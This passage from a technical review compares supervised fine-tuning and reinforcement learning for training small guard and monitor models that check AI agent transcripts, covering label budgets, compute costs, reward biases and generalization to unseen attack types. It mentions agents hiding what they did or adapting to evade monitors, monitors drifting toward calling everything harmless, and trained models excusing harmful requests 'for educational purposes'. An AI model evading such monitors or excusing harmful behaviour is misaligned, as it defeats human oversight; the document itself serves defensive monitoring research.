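The guard trained on 5,000 examples with reasons did as well on the safety benchmarks as the one trained on the full set. Sreedhar and colleagues drew four random subsets at each of several sizes, and average F1 was 74.6% with 500 examples, 78.0% with 1,000, 82.8% with 2,500 and 84.0% with 5,000. With 500 examples, the guard did worse than the untrained model.

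This curve mostly reflects the number of training steps. With five passes through the data and batches of 32, 500 examples give about 80 updates and 5,000 give about 780. The table's 82.8% for 500 examples apparently comes from a separate run with 50 passes, which also gives about 780 updates. With equal numbers of updates, ten times as many labels added only one or two points. The learning rate was at most a tenth of that used in some other guard projects, which would have made short runs look even worse. A developer with few labels should try more passes or a higher learning rate before paying for more labels.

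Sreedhar and colleagues found that a guard trained on 5,000 examples with reasons beat one trained on the full set with only verdicts, by one point on the safety benchmarks and by almost three on custom policies. They conclude that guards trained on reasons need less data than guards trained on verdicts. Their results don't establish this, because they trained the verdict-only guard just once, on the full set, and it might also have reached 83% with 5,000 examples.

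The benefit on custom policies may not extend to smaller models. In a repeat of the comparison on Gemma-3-4B, reasons raised F1 by 2.3 points on the safety benchmarks but by only 0.3 points on custom policies.

These comparisons are between two kinds of SFT, so they don't directly measure how many labels RL needs. Sreedhar and colleagues tried GRPO separately. Their best attempt started from a guard trained on 5,000 reasons and used cases the guard got right only some of the time. Average F1 fell by 1.1%, even though they had tried several learning rates, sampling temperatures and group sizes. The RL runs took 4 to 8 hours, compared with 1 to 4 for SFT.

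Two other guard projects report, in less detail, that more data eventually stopped helping. *PSRT* (2025) presents a way to speed up reasoning guards by supplying the reasoning in advance, and reports that 2,500 to 5,000 examples were enough and that 40,000 brought no significant improvement. However, its experiments started from GuardReasoner models, which had already trained on about 127,000 examples. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained a guard that checks chats against rules written by the operator. They found that the guard's overall performance stopped improving at 11,000 examples of GRPO training. Further training helped with custom rules but hurt performance on ordinary safety cases.

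### A step checker trained on 1% of the labels

Khalifa and colleagues report a much larger reduction in labelled data for models that check mathematical solutions step by step. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write critiques of solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people have labelled each step as right or wrong. They kept 1,000 critiques whose verdict on every step matched the human labels and ran SFT on them, which used about 8,000 step labels. Their fully supervised baseline trained the same base model on verdicts alone, using all 712,000 step labels from 98,000 solutions.

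The 14-billion-parameter checker trained on critiques beat the fully supervised one by up to 8 points of F1 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions. The checkers also chose among several candidate answers in two fields absent from training. The answers chosen by the checker trained on critiques were more accurate, by 8 points in physics and 4.5 in programming.

The prompted baselines were weaker, partly because many of their answers had no readable verdict. The table shows the share of such answers and the F1 on ProcessBench's olympiad problems, where random guessing scores 39.1%.

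| Checker | Prompted F1 | Unreadable | F1 after SFT | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 5.0% | 51.4% | 76.3% | 1.4% |
| 7B | 44.8% | 18.2% | 73.4% | 1.1% |
| 14B | 72.8% | 13.3% | 87.3% | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6% | 7.9% | 73.1% | 15.1% |

Much of the smallest model's gain came from learning to finish its answer in the right format. Khalifa and colleagues raised the 14-billion-parameter model's prompted score from 72.8% to 77.7% by asking it to find the first wrong step instead of giving only an overall verdict. This closed about a third of the gap to its trained score.

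The label count leaves out the teacher's output and the base models' earlier training. The teacher had to write about a million tokens of critiques that passed the filter, plus the ones that failed. The base models had already learned to reason at length. Makers of small models can get that ability for free from published weights, but someone still had to do the training.

In another test, Khalifa and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter checker on 128,000 critiques that reached the right overall verdict, whether or not they judged each step correctly. It was clearly worse than one trained on 65,000 critiques with every step verified. For a monitor of agents, checking every step would mean labelling each action in a transcript, which takes far more work than giving one verdict. The experiment is evidence for collecting detailed labels on fewer transcripts, at least for rationale SFT.

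### Whether RL needs fewer labels than SFT

Nobody appears to have published a plot of an agent monitor's accuracy against the number of labels for both SFT and RL. Hoover and colleagues tested SFT on 500 to 80,000 examples and GRPO on 3,000 to 15,000, but did not report scores for the different sizes. Other developers' training sets range from Canale's 1,208 alerts to Yang and colleagues' 153,581 examples. This range is little help in estimating how many labels each method needs, because it is so wide and the tasks and tests differed.

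In the closest comparison, Liu and colleagues at Meta trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of Meta's moderation tasks. They measured the share of violations the model caught at a threshold where 90% of its alarms were correct. RL on a few hundred labels often matched or beat SFT on tens of thousands. Adding RL after SFT on a few thousand labels raised this share by 5 to 15 points, but the gain shrank as the SFT set grew.

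To reduce the labels further on one task, they sampled six answers per case from an untrained Qwen3-8B and kept only the 61 of 677 cases on which the answers differed. GRPO on those 61 reached an F1 of 88%, compared with 87% on all 677. This fits the earlier result that GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts with the same reward. Selecting cases this way could also save labelling work, because a developer can find these cases before anyone labels them. The model already answered more than 80% of the cases correctly all six times, so training had to make an existing skill more reliable, which may take few labels.

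However, these label counts leave out other feedback used in RL. Liu and colleagues rewarded the model for correct verdicts, for the right format and length, and for reasoning that a stronger model approved or that met a human-written rubric. On one task, Qwen3-8B's F1 was 49% with only the verdict and format rewards and 61% with all four. When they rewarded only the verdict, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50.

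The RL examples were also drawn in the same way as the company's reference labels, and are described as high quality. If the tens of thousands of supervised examples were noisier, some of RL's apparent advantage came from better labels. Running SFT for many passes over the few hundred RL examples would test this.

RL needed a lot of computation to work with fewer labels. On the first task, the model caught 17% of violations when trained with 8 rollouts per case, 31% with 32 and 65% with 64. On the second, it caught 53% with 8 rollouts and at most 64% with more. Raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 also increased the catch rate on the first task from 18% to 81%. A small laboratory that used the same number of labels but only 8 rollouts per case and small batches might get a much worse monitor.

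By contrast, results from other tasks favour SFT. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that, in tests of reasoning about images, SFT beat GRPO with 1,000 to 5,000 examples, and SFT on 2,000 examples matched GRPO on 20,000. GRPO kept improving with more data, while SFT levelled off. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained models to diagnose simulated failures in AI training runs. SFT on 1,200 worked answers raised the score from 0.31 to 0.79, while 15 steps of GRPO left it at 0.31.

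Fifteen steps is a very short run, so that last result is weak evidence against RL. The two sets of findings are also compatible, because a worked answer can teach a model something it doesn't know, while RL can only reinforce answers the model already produces. RL should therefore need few labels when the untrained monitor is often right but inconsistent, and many when it rarely recognises the misbehaviour. A developer could find out which case applies by sampling several answers to each example in a small labelled set.

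### A budget for 1,000 transcripts

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled transcripts. In RL with eight rollouts of 500 tokens each, the monitor writes

$$1{,}000 \times 8 \times 500 = 4{,}000{,}000$$

tokens per pass through the data. Label SFT needs only 1,000 verdict tokens. This suggests that RL costs 4,000 times as much, but both methods must also read the transcripts, which usually contain far more text than the verdicts.

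If each of the 1,000 transcripts has 5,000 tokens, reading them all once means processing 5 million tokens. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as reading or writing one, because the model must also compute gradients. If reading or writing one token counts as one unit of computation, each pass of label SFT therefore takes about 15 million units.

In RL, the model first processes the transcripts and generates the rollouts, which takes 9 million units of computation. The update takes another 27 million units if the software processes each transcript once and shares the result among the eight rollouts. If the software processes the transcript again for every rollout, it trains on 44 million tokens and the update takes 132 million units.

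| Work on 1,000 transcripts | Output tokens | Cost, million units |
|---|---|---|
| Label SFT, one pass | 1,000 | 15 |
| Rationale SFT, one pass, 500-token reasons | 500,000 | 16.5 |
| A teacher ten times larger writes the reasons | 500,000 | 55 |
| RL, one pass, shared reading | 4 million | 36 |
| RL, one pass, repeated reading | 4 million | 141 |
| Testing 15 prompts with one-token verdicts | 15,000 | 75 |

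RL therefore takes about 2.4 to 9.4 times as much arithmetic as label SFT. The gap in time is usually wider, because a model writes tokens one after another but can read a whole transcript in parallel. The table also excludes the extra computation for attention over long texts. StepGuard's running times give a rough check. SFT took about 1.2 GPU-seconds per example per pass, and RL took about 5.4 if it made one pass. StepGuard's SFT targets contained written reasons, so the comparison with label SFT is inexact.

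The prompt search takes as much computation as five passes of label SFT, because the monitor reads every transcript 15 times. A developer can avoid much of this computation by testing the prompts on fewer transcripts.

RL needs more computation than the table shows because groups whose answers are all right or all wrong don't contribute to training. If only 100 of the 1,000 groups contain both right and wrong answers, the developer can skip the other 900 in the update but still has to generate them. With repeated reading, the pass then takes about 22 million units, or 220,000 for each transcript that contributes to training. Label SFT takes 15,000 per transcript. The waste in Canale's experiment was similar or worse.

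Actual computing time also varies with the hardware and the inputs. *MobileGrail* reports about 7 minutes per GRPO update on eight GPUs, or almost one GPU-hour. StepGuard's RL stage averaged about a tenth of a GPU-hour per update, assuming each example appeared once.

Searching for good settings can take more computation than the final training run. Hoover and colleagues list three learning rates, five batch sizes and three rollout counts for GRPO, or 45 combinations for each model size. At 141 million units each, 45 single-pass runs would take about 6.3 billion units, slightly more than the deployed monitor would need to read a million transcripts.

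### Tokens spent on each check

For an operator who checks millions of transcripts, a single training run takes little computation compared with running the monitor. Reading a million transcripts of 5,000 tokens takes 5 billion units, and the most compute-intensive RL pass in the table would add less than 3% to that. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning on every transcript would add 10%, and averaging eight such answers would add 80%.

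Reasoning can increase the time per check by more than it increases the computation. For *GuardReasoner*, Liu and colleagues measured 260 output tokens per check with reasoning and 17 without, with average times of 36 and 14 milliseconds. No model of that size could generate 260 tokens one after another in 36 milliseconds on one graphics processor, so these times must be averages over many checks running at once. An agent would wait much longer for a single answer.

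Shortening the reasons makes a guard faster with little loss in performance on familiar policies. Sreedhar and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 shorten its reasons from about 300 tokens to a single sentence of about 15. F1 on the safety benchmarks stayed at 84.1%, while the extra time compared with a guard that gives only a verdict fell from 171% to 35%. But F1 on custom policies dropped by more than two points, so an operator who changes the rules often may want the longer reasons.

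They also trained a guard on reasons for half the examples and verdicts alone for the other half, with a marker in the prompt showing which to give. With reasoning switched off, it scored 1.5 points higher on the safety benchmarks than the guard trained only on verdicts, using the same computation per check. With reasoning switched on, it did slightly better on custom policies. A monitor can therefore benefit from a teacher's reasons without spending computation on writing its own when it checks familiar policies.

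RL can also shorten answers. *ProGuard* (2025), which describes guards for text and images, compared three starting points for RL on a 7-billion-parameter model. The guard trained with RL alone averaged 52 tokens of reasoning, compared with 66 for one that started from a reasoning model and 114 for one that started from SFT. None of the three was best on every test. Using fewer tokens is useful only if the guard stays accurate, and in Meta's experiment shrinking explanations were a sign that the model had stopped reasoning.

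Training can replace repeated sampling too. On one of Meta's tasks, a single answer from the model after SFT was right 72% of the time, and a majority vote over 32 answers was right 77% of the time. After RL, a single answer was right 82% of the time. An operator checking a large volume of transcripts would soon save more computation than the RL training used, because the SFT model needs 32 answers per check and is still less accurate.

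## Evidence from judges, error detectors and reasoning tasks

Few experiments have trained the same small monitor with both SFT and RL on the same data, and their results disagree. Researchers have compared the two methods more often on other tasks, such as judging which of two answers is better, finding errors in a text and solving mathematics problems. Judging and error detection are much like monitoring, since all three involve reading a text and deciding what is wrong with it.

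These results are weaker evidence about monitoring because the tasks differ from it in several ways. Test sets for judges and error detectors contain many positive cases, whereas perhaps 1 agent transcript in thousands is bad. Nobody in these tests is trying to fool the model, but an agent might hide what it did, or change its methods once it learned what the monitor catches. Many monitors also return a one-word verdict, which is far easier to guess than the answer to a mathematics problem.

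### Judges that compare two answers

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models to compare two chatbot answers to the same question. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, and the higher score wins. The training data was JudgeLM, which has 100,000 comparisons scored by GPT-4. They trained one set of judges with SFT and another with GRPO, starting from the same Qwen2.5 chat models. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the labels about which answer won, or whether the two tied.

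| Judge | JudgeLM test (GPT-4's labels) | PandaLM test (human labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, prompted | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| 3B, SFT | 83.6% | 70.6% |
| 3B, RL | 83.7% | 77.7% |
| 7B, prompted | 76.9% | 64.0% |
| 7B, SFT | 82.0% | 73.6% |
| 7B, RL | 83.7% | 78.3% |

RL barely beat SFT on new cases from JudgeLM, the training source, but it led by 5 to 7 points on PandaLM, where people wrote the labels. Chen and colleagues emphasise F1, on which the 3-billion-parameter judges are almost 10 points apart even on JudgeLM. That gap is doubtful because the scores probably mix two ways of averaging. F1 equals the harmonic mean of the listed precision and recall for the other five Qwen judges on this test, but not for the 3-billion-parameter SFT judge.

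The RL judge's lead on PandaLM may come from reasoning as much as from RL, because it reasons before it gives its scores. In the one SFT answer that Chen and colleagues print, the judge writes "5,5" and only then explains, so the explanation can't affect the scores. Reasoning alone can make a large difference to a small model. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test of finding unsupported passages in text, reports that a prompted Qwen3-4B's F1 rose from 0.30 without reasoning to 0.44 with it. Without reasoning, the model often flagged passages in texts that had no errors. The gain for another small model, OLMo-3-7B, was only 0.04.

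The RL reward also depended on GPT-4's scores. A judge earned 2 points for picking the better answer and lost 1.5 for picking the wrong one, but it could earn up to 1.2 more for giving scores close to GPT-4's and for leaving a gap between the answers' scores at least as wide as GPT-4's. Without these bonuses, the 7-billion-parameter RL judge agreed with the human labels 75.8% of the time, which cuts its lead over SFT from 4.7 percentage points to 2.2. Most labels for monitors are just "bad" or "harmless", so a monitor's developer would usually have to do without the bonuses.

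Part of RL's gain over prompting comes from how the judges handle ties. When Chen and colleagues left out the cases that people had called a tie and counted a predicted tie as a vote for the first answer, the prompted 7-billion-parameter judge's score rose from 64.0% to 74.5% and the RL judge's from 78.3% to 83.6%. This reduced RL's gain over prompting from 14 points to 9. They did not score the SFT judges this way.

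*JudgeLRM* relates RL's benefit to how much reasoning a case needs. Chen and colleagues prompted a model to rate this need from 1 to 10, and counted cases rated 5 or more as needing reasoning. They then compared the 7-billion-parameter judges' F1 across five categories of PandaLM questions.

| Category | Cases that need reasoning | SFT's gain over prompting | RL's lead over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
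| Office software | 7% | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networks | 12% | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Search | 19% | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| Everyday tools | 24% | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Entertainment | 29% | 5.6 | 4.5 |

RL's lead over SFT grows steadily with the share of cases that need reasoning, as the training objectives would suggest. But an SFT judge that scores before explaining would fall behind on such cases however the other judge was trained. RL's total gain over the prompted model is 15 points for office software and 10 for entertainment. It isn't larger in the reasoning-heavy categories, so the pattern comes from SFT helping less in those categories. Each category has only 104 to 195 cases, which gives a standard error of several points.

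Rewarding longer reasoning may not improve a monitor. When Chen and colleagues added a small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, agreement with the human labels stayed the same and F1 fell by almost 4 points.

### Detectors of unsupported text

A language model hallucinates when it states something that its sources don't support. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors that read a source and a response and list the unsupported passages. This task is closer to monitoring than choosing between two answers is, because the detector must look for faults in a response that may have none.

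The experiments used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked hallucinated passages in summaries, answers to questions and articles written from structured data. About 35% of the test responses contain at least one hallucinated passage. The SFT detectors learned to list these passages directly. The RL detectors started from the same Qwen2.5 chat models, with no supervised stage, and learned to reason before giving the list.

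Su and colleagues chose RL because of a preliminary test on a 7-billion-parameter model. Asking the model to reason didn't improve its results when it gave only one answer, but when they sampled many answers and kept the best, it did much better with reasoning than without. The model could therefore find the right passages occasionally, and RL could reinforce those successes.

The table gives averages over the three kinds of text. Precision is the share of flagged characters that people also marked, and recall is the share of characters people marked that the detector flagged.

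| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, prompted to reason | 26.2% | 12.3% | 16.2% |
| 7B, SFT | 54.1% | 47.0% | 50.1% |
| 7B, GRPO | 64.9% | 47.3% | 54.2% |
| 7B, corrected GRPO | 62.9% | 51.2% | 55.9% |
| 14B, prompted to reason | 39.7% | 25.4% | 27.3% |
| 14B, SFT | 57.4% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| 14B, corrected GRPO | 61.3% | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| OpenAI's o3, prompted to reason | 43.2% | 63.0% | 51.2% |

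SFT accounted for 85% to 90% of the total improvement, and RL added another 3 to 6 points. The prompts asked for "hallucinations" without defining them or explaining where a passage should begin and end. Even GPT-5 reached only 42.2%, with a precision of 30%. Much of what SFT and RL taught was probably the annotators' conventions, and a better prompt might have conveyed some of them.

Su and colleagues found that RL with reasoning beat SFT on labels alone. They conclude that RL is necessary for this task, but their experiment doesn't establish that, because the SFT detectors never reasoned. The researchers had no written reasoning to train them on, and didn't try SFT on the model's own correct answers.

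#### Why GRPO favoured "no hallucination"

During training, the GRPO detector's recall declined while its precision stayed high, because it increasingly returned an empty list. It learned to do this because an empty list earns the full reward of 1 on a clean text, while the reward on a text with an error is the F1 of the flagged passages, which is high only if the detector finds the right words.

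Suppose that on a clean text, four of eight rollouts return an empty list and four flag something. After GRPO's normalisation, the empty lists have an advantage of +1 and the other rollouts −1. On a text with an error, suppose the split is the same, but the four empty lists earn 0 and the four rollouts that flag something earn 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. Flagging then has an average advantage of +0.47 and the empty list −0.47. Averaged over both texts, the empty list has an advantage of +0.26 and flagging −0.26, even though half of the texts contain an error.

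Lowering the reward for a correct empty list wouldn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the change. Su and colleagues instead multiply the advantages on clean texts by 0.5 after the division, a method they call Class-Aware Policy Optimization. In the example, this brings the two choices almost level. StepGuard's Balance-GRPO is similar but adjusts the weighting during training.

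The correction raised average recall by 4 points and F1 by 1.7. Nearly all of the reliable gain came from articles written from structured data, where F1 rose from 56.3% to 60.4%. F1 fell slightly on summaries, and the 1.4-point gain on answers to questions was well within the standard deviation of 4.4.

Su and colleagues also tried removing the division and multiplying the reward for a correct empty list by 0.1, 0.5 or 1. They describe the results as worse than ordinary GRPO, but a multiplier of 0.5 reached 54.7%, slightly above GRPO's 54.2%. Increasing the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 raised precision from 54% to 64% and lowered recall from 52% to 46%. Without the division, the size of the reward did control how readily the detector flagged, which agrees with the algebra for monitors.

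Canale's triage model also shifted towards answering "harmless" under GRPO, but its reward was different. Su and colleagues' explanation applies to any monitor that is rewarded more for a correct "harmless" than for a partly correct description of misbehaviour. Rewards for quoting the offending passage can easily create this imbalance.

#### Short errors and weak reasoning

A single bad command in a long transcript resembles a very short hallucination. *SOPO* (2026) tests GRPO on such cases with a 4-billion-parameter detector. On logical errors that took up 0.5% to 1% of the text, ordinary GRPO reached an F1 of only 0.31. Adding guiding questions raised it to 0.40, and also adding a written diagnosis of the error raised it to 0.56. Rewarding the final answer was evidently a poor way to train the detector on subtle errors, and more explicit help with the reasoning made up much of the shortfall.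 On texts with exactly one error, where the detector had trouble with false alarms, the full method raised F1 only from 0.56 to 0.58.

Detectors can also reach correct verdicts through poor reasoning. In *RLSeek*, Huang, Wen and colleagues found that when existing reasoning detectors made wrong predictions, their reasoning tended not to refer to evidence in the source. Su and colleagues print an example with the same weakness but a correct verdict. Their detector flags a claim that a restaurant offers catering. They describe its reasoning as faithful, but it only repeats that the claim "seems inconsistent" and suggests a typing error, without mentioning that the restaurant's data has no attribute for catering.

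Su and colleagues tested whether an RL detector generalises to a new kind of text by training it on two of the three kinds and testing it on the third. It clearly beat the prompted Qwen models and came close to a detector trained on all three. The test didn't include an SFT detector, so it shows that RL's gains can carry over to a new kind of text, but not that they carry over better than SFT's.

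### Whether SFT memorises and RL generalises

The belief that RL generalises better than SFT comes in large part from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model on two tasks, then tested it with a changed rule in each. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave directions such as "north" in training and had to use ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt stated the new rule each time.

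| Task under the changed rule | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card scores are the share of games solved, and the navigation scores are the share of correct steps. RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. Both methods started from a model that had already had some SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary for a stable answer format. Their result therefore supports following some SFT with RL rather than with more SFT, but provides little evidence about RL alone.

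The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to come from a loss of navigation skill. Picking at random from the few allowed turns would score much higher, so the SFT model was probably still answering "north" and "east". This resembles the sticking that Martin and Roger found in monitors and largely fixed without RL by varying the training instructions.

Jin and colleagues repeated the card game in text and tracked the scores through training. Llama-3.2-11B's success rate under the changed rule rose to 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end of SFT, and returned to 15.4% after RL. Qwen2.5-7B went from 19.7% to 17.1% and back to 19.7%. RL restored much of the performance lost during long SFT, but it did not beat the best early SFT checkpoint on either model. When SFT continued for too long, RL could no longer restore the lost performance.

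These figures are less precise than they look. They are all multiples of 1/234, which suggests a test of 234 hands. Qwen's loss and recovery would then amount to about six hands, but Llama's loss is too large to be due to chance. The paper is an unfinished draft, with notes between its writers still in the text.

Stopping SFT early may take less compute than RL, but it requires a way to choose the checkpoint. Jin and colleagues found the best one by testing under the changed rule. Success under the original rule kept rising throughout SFT, so ordinary validation would have favored the last checkpoint. A monitor's developer could hold back one known attack type to choose the stopping point, though the best point for that attack may not be best for another.

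Jin and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no further training. A weight matrix can be described by a set of directions and how much it stretches each one. Training had rotated the directions but hardly changed the amounts of stretch. Restoring the original directions for the top 20% of stretch amounts, or in the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70% to 80% of performance under the changed rule.

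#### Longer training and better data

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that many reported failures of SFT come from short training, poor data or weak models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without earlier chat training, on 20,480 mathematics problems. They used long solutions written by Qwen3-32B as targets, keeping only those with the right answer.

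After one pass through the data, a model trained only on mathematics had improved at mathematics, but several of its other abilities had barely changed or got worse, as earlier studies had found. With eight passes, its scores on other tasks typically dipped and then rose above their starting level. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 95.1% on MATH500, a mathematics test, from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions.

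Repetition mattered more than the number of examples. With 640 updates in each case, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, while one pass over about 20,000 gave 46.8%. This fits Canale's result that a second pass of supervised training reduced misses on held-out attacks. Developers with few labels may therefore benefit from training on them repeatedly.

The quality of the answers mattered too. Training on short solutions of mixed quality to the same problems lowered programming accuracy from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on long solutions to a simple number game, which contain almost no mathematical knowledge, raised it to 43.8%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned general habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that read images, also explains the difference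 between the methods in terms of the training data and proposes filtering it.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same base model and problem pool, with the same batch size, maximum answer length and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but results on general abilities were mixed. They warn that this doesn't establish a general advantage for SFT, because they did not match total computation and GRPO depends heavily on the reward and on keeping the model's answers varied. SFT also had the benefit of a larger model's solutions, while GRPO used only attempts by the model being trained.

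Smaller models benefited less from the same training. The 8-billion-parameter model gained only 2 points on programming, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved little or got worse on every test. The 1.7-billion-parameter model kept writing very long answers, which suggests that it copied the style of the solutions without learning to use the method. Rationale SFT on a very small monitor could fail in the same way, although the much shorter rationales in GuardReasoner's data did help a 1-billion-parameter guard.

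Long reasoning also made the models less safe. After training, they complied with harmful requests more often, and 67% of their responses contained excuses such as "for educational purposes", compared with 6% before. A monitor doesn't have to refuse requests, but one that has learned to make excuses might also excuse an agent's bad behavior, though Ren and colleagues did not test this.

#### What counts as "out of distribution"

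*RL's Razor* (2025) makes a separate claim, that a model forgets less of what it could already do when trained with RL than with SFT. One proposed reason is that RL trains on the model's own answers, so it tends to change the model less. Ren and colleagues point out that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure this kind of retention, and that a model can keep its old abilities without gaining any that carry over to new tasks. Jin and colleagues mix up retention and transfer, since they define "out of distribution" as general abilities from before fine-tuning but test a changed rule in the same game.

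| Work | What changes in the test | Nearest equivalent for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, Jin and colleagues | A rule stated in the prompt | The operator edits the written policy |
| Su and colleagues | The kind of text to check | Agents start working in a new environment |
| Ren and colleagues | The subject and the task | The developer trains on a neighbouring task |
| *RL's Razor* | Nothing new; the test covers old abilities | The monitor must still follow general instructions |

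None of these is a held-out attack type. In the card game, the prompt specifies exactly what has changed, so a model can work out the answer by reading it carefully. When a new attack appears, the monitor's prompt stays the same, and the monitor has to recognise that the unfamiliar behaviour fits a definition it already has. A model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

Hallucination detection could provide a closer test. An experimenter could train detectors with SFT and with GRPO to reason before they answer, using only wrong numbers and dates as training errors. The experimenter could then test them on logical errors with the same prompt. The errors still wouldn't adapt to the detector, but the test would show which method best teaches a small model to recognise a kind of error it has never seen labelled.
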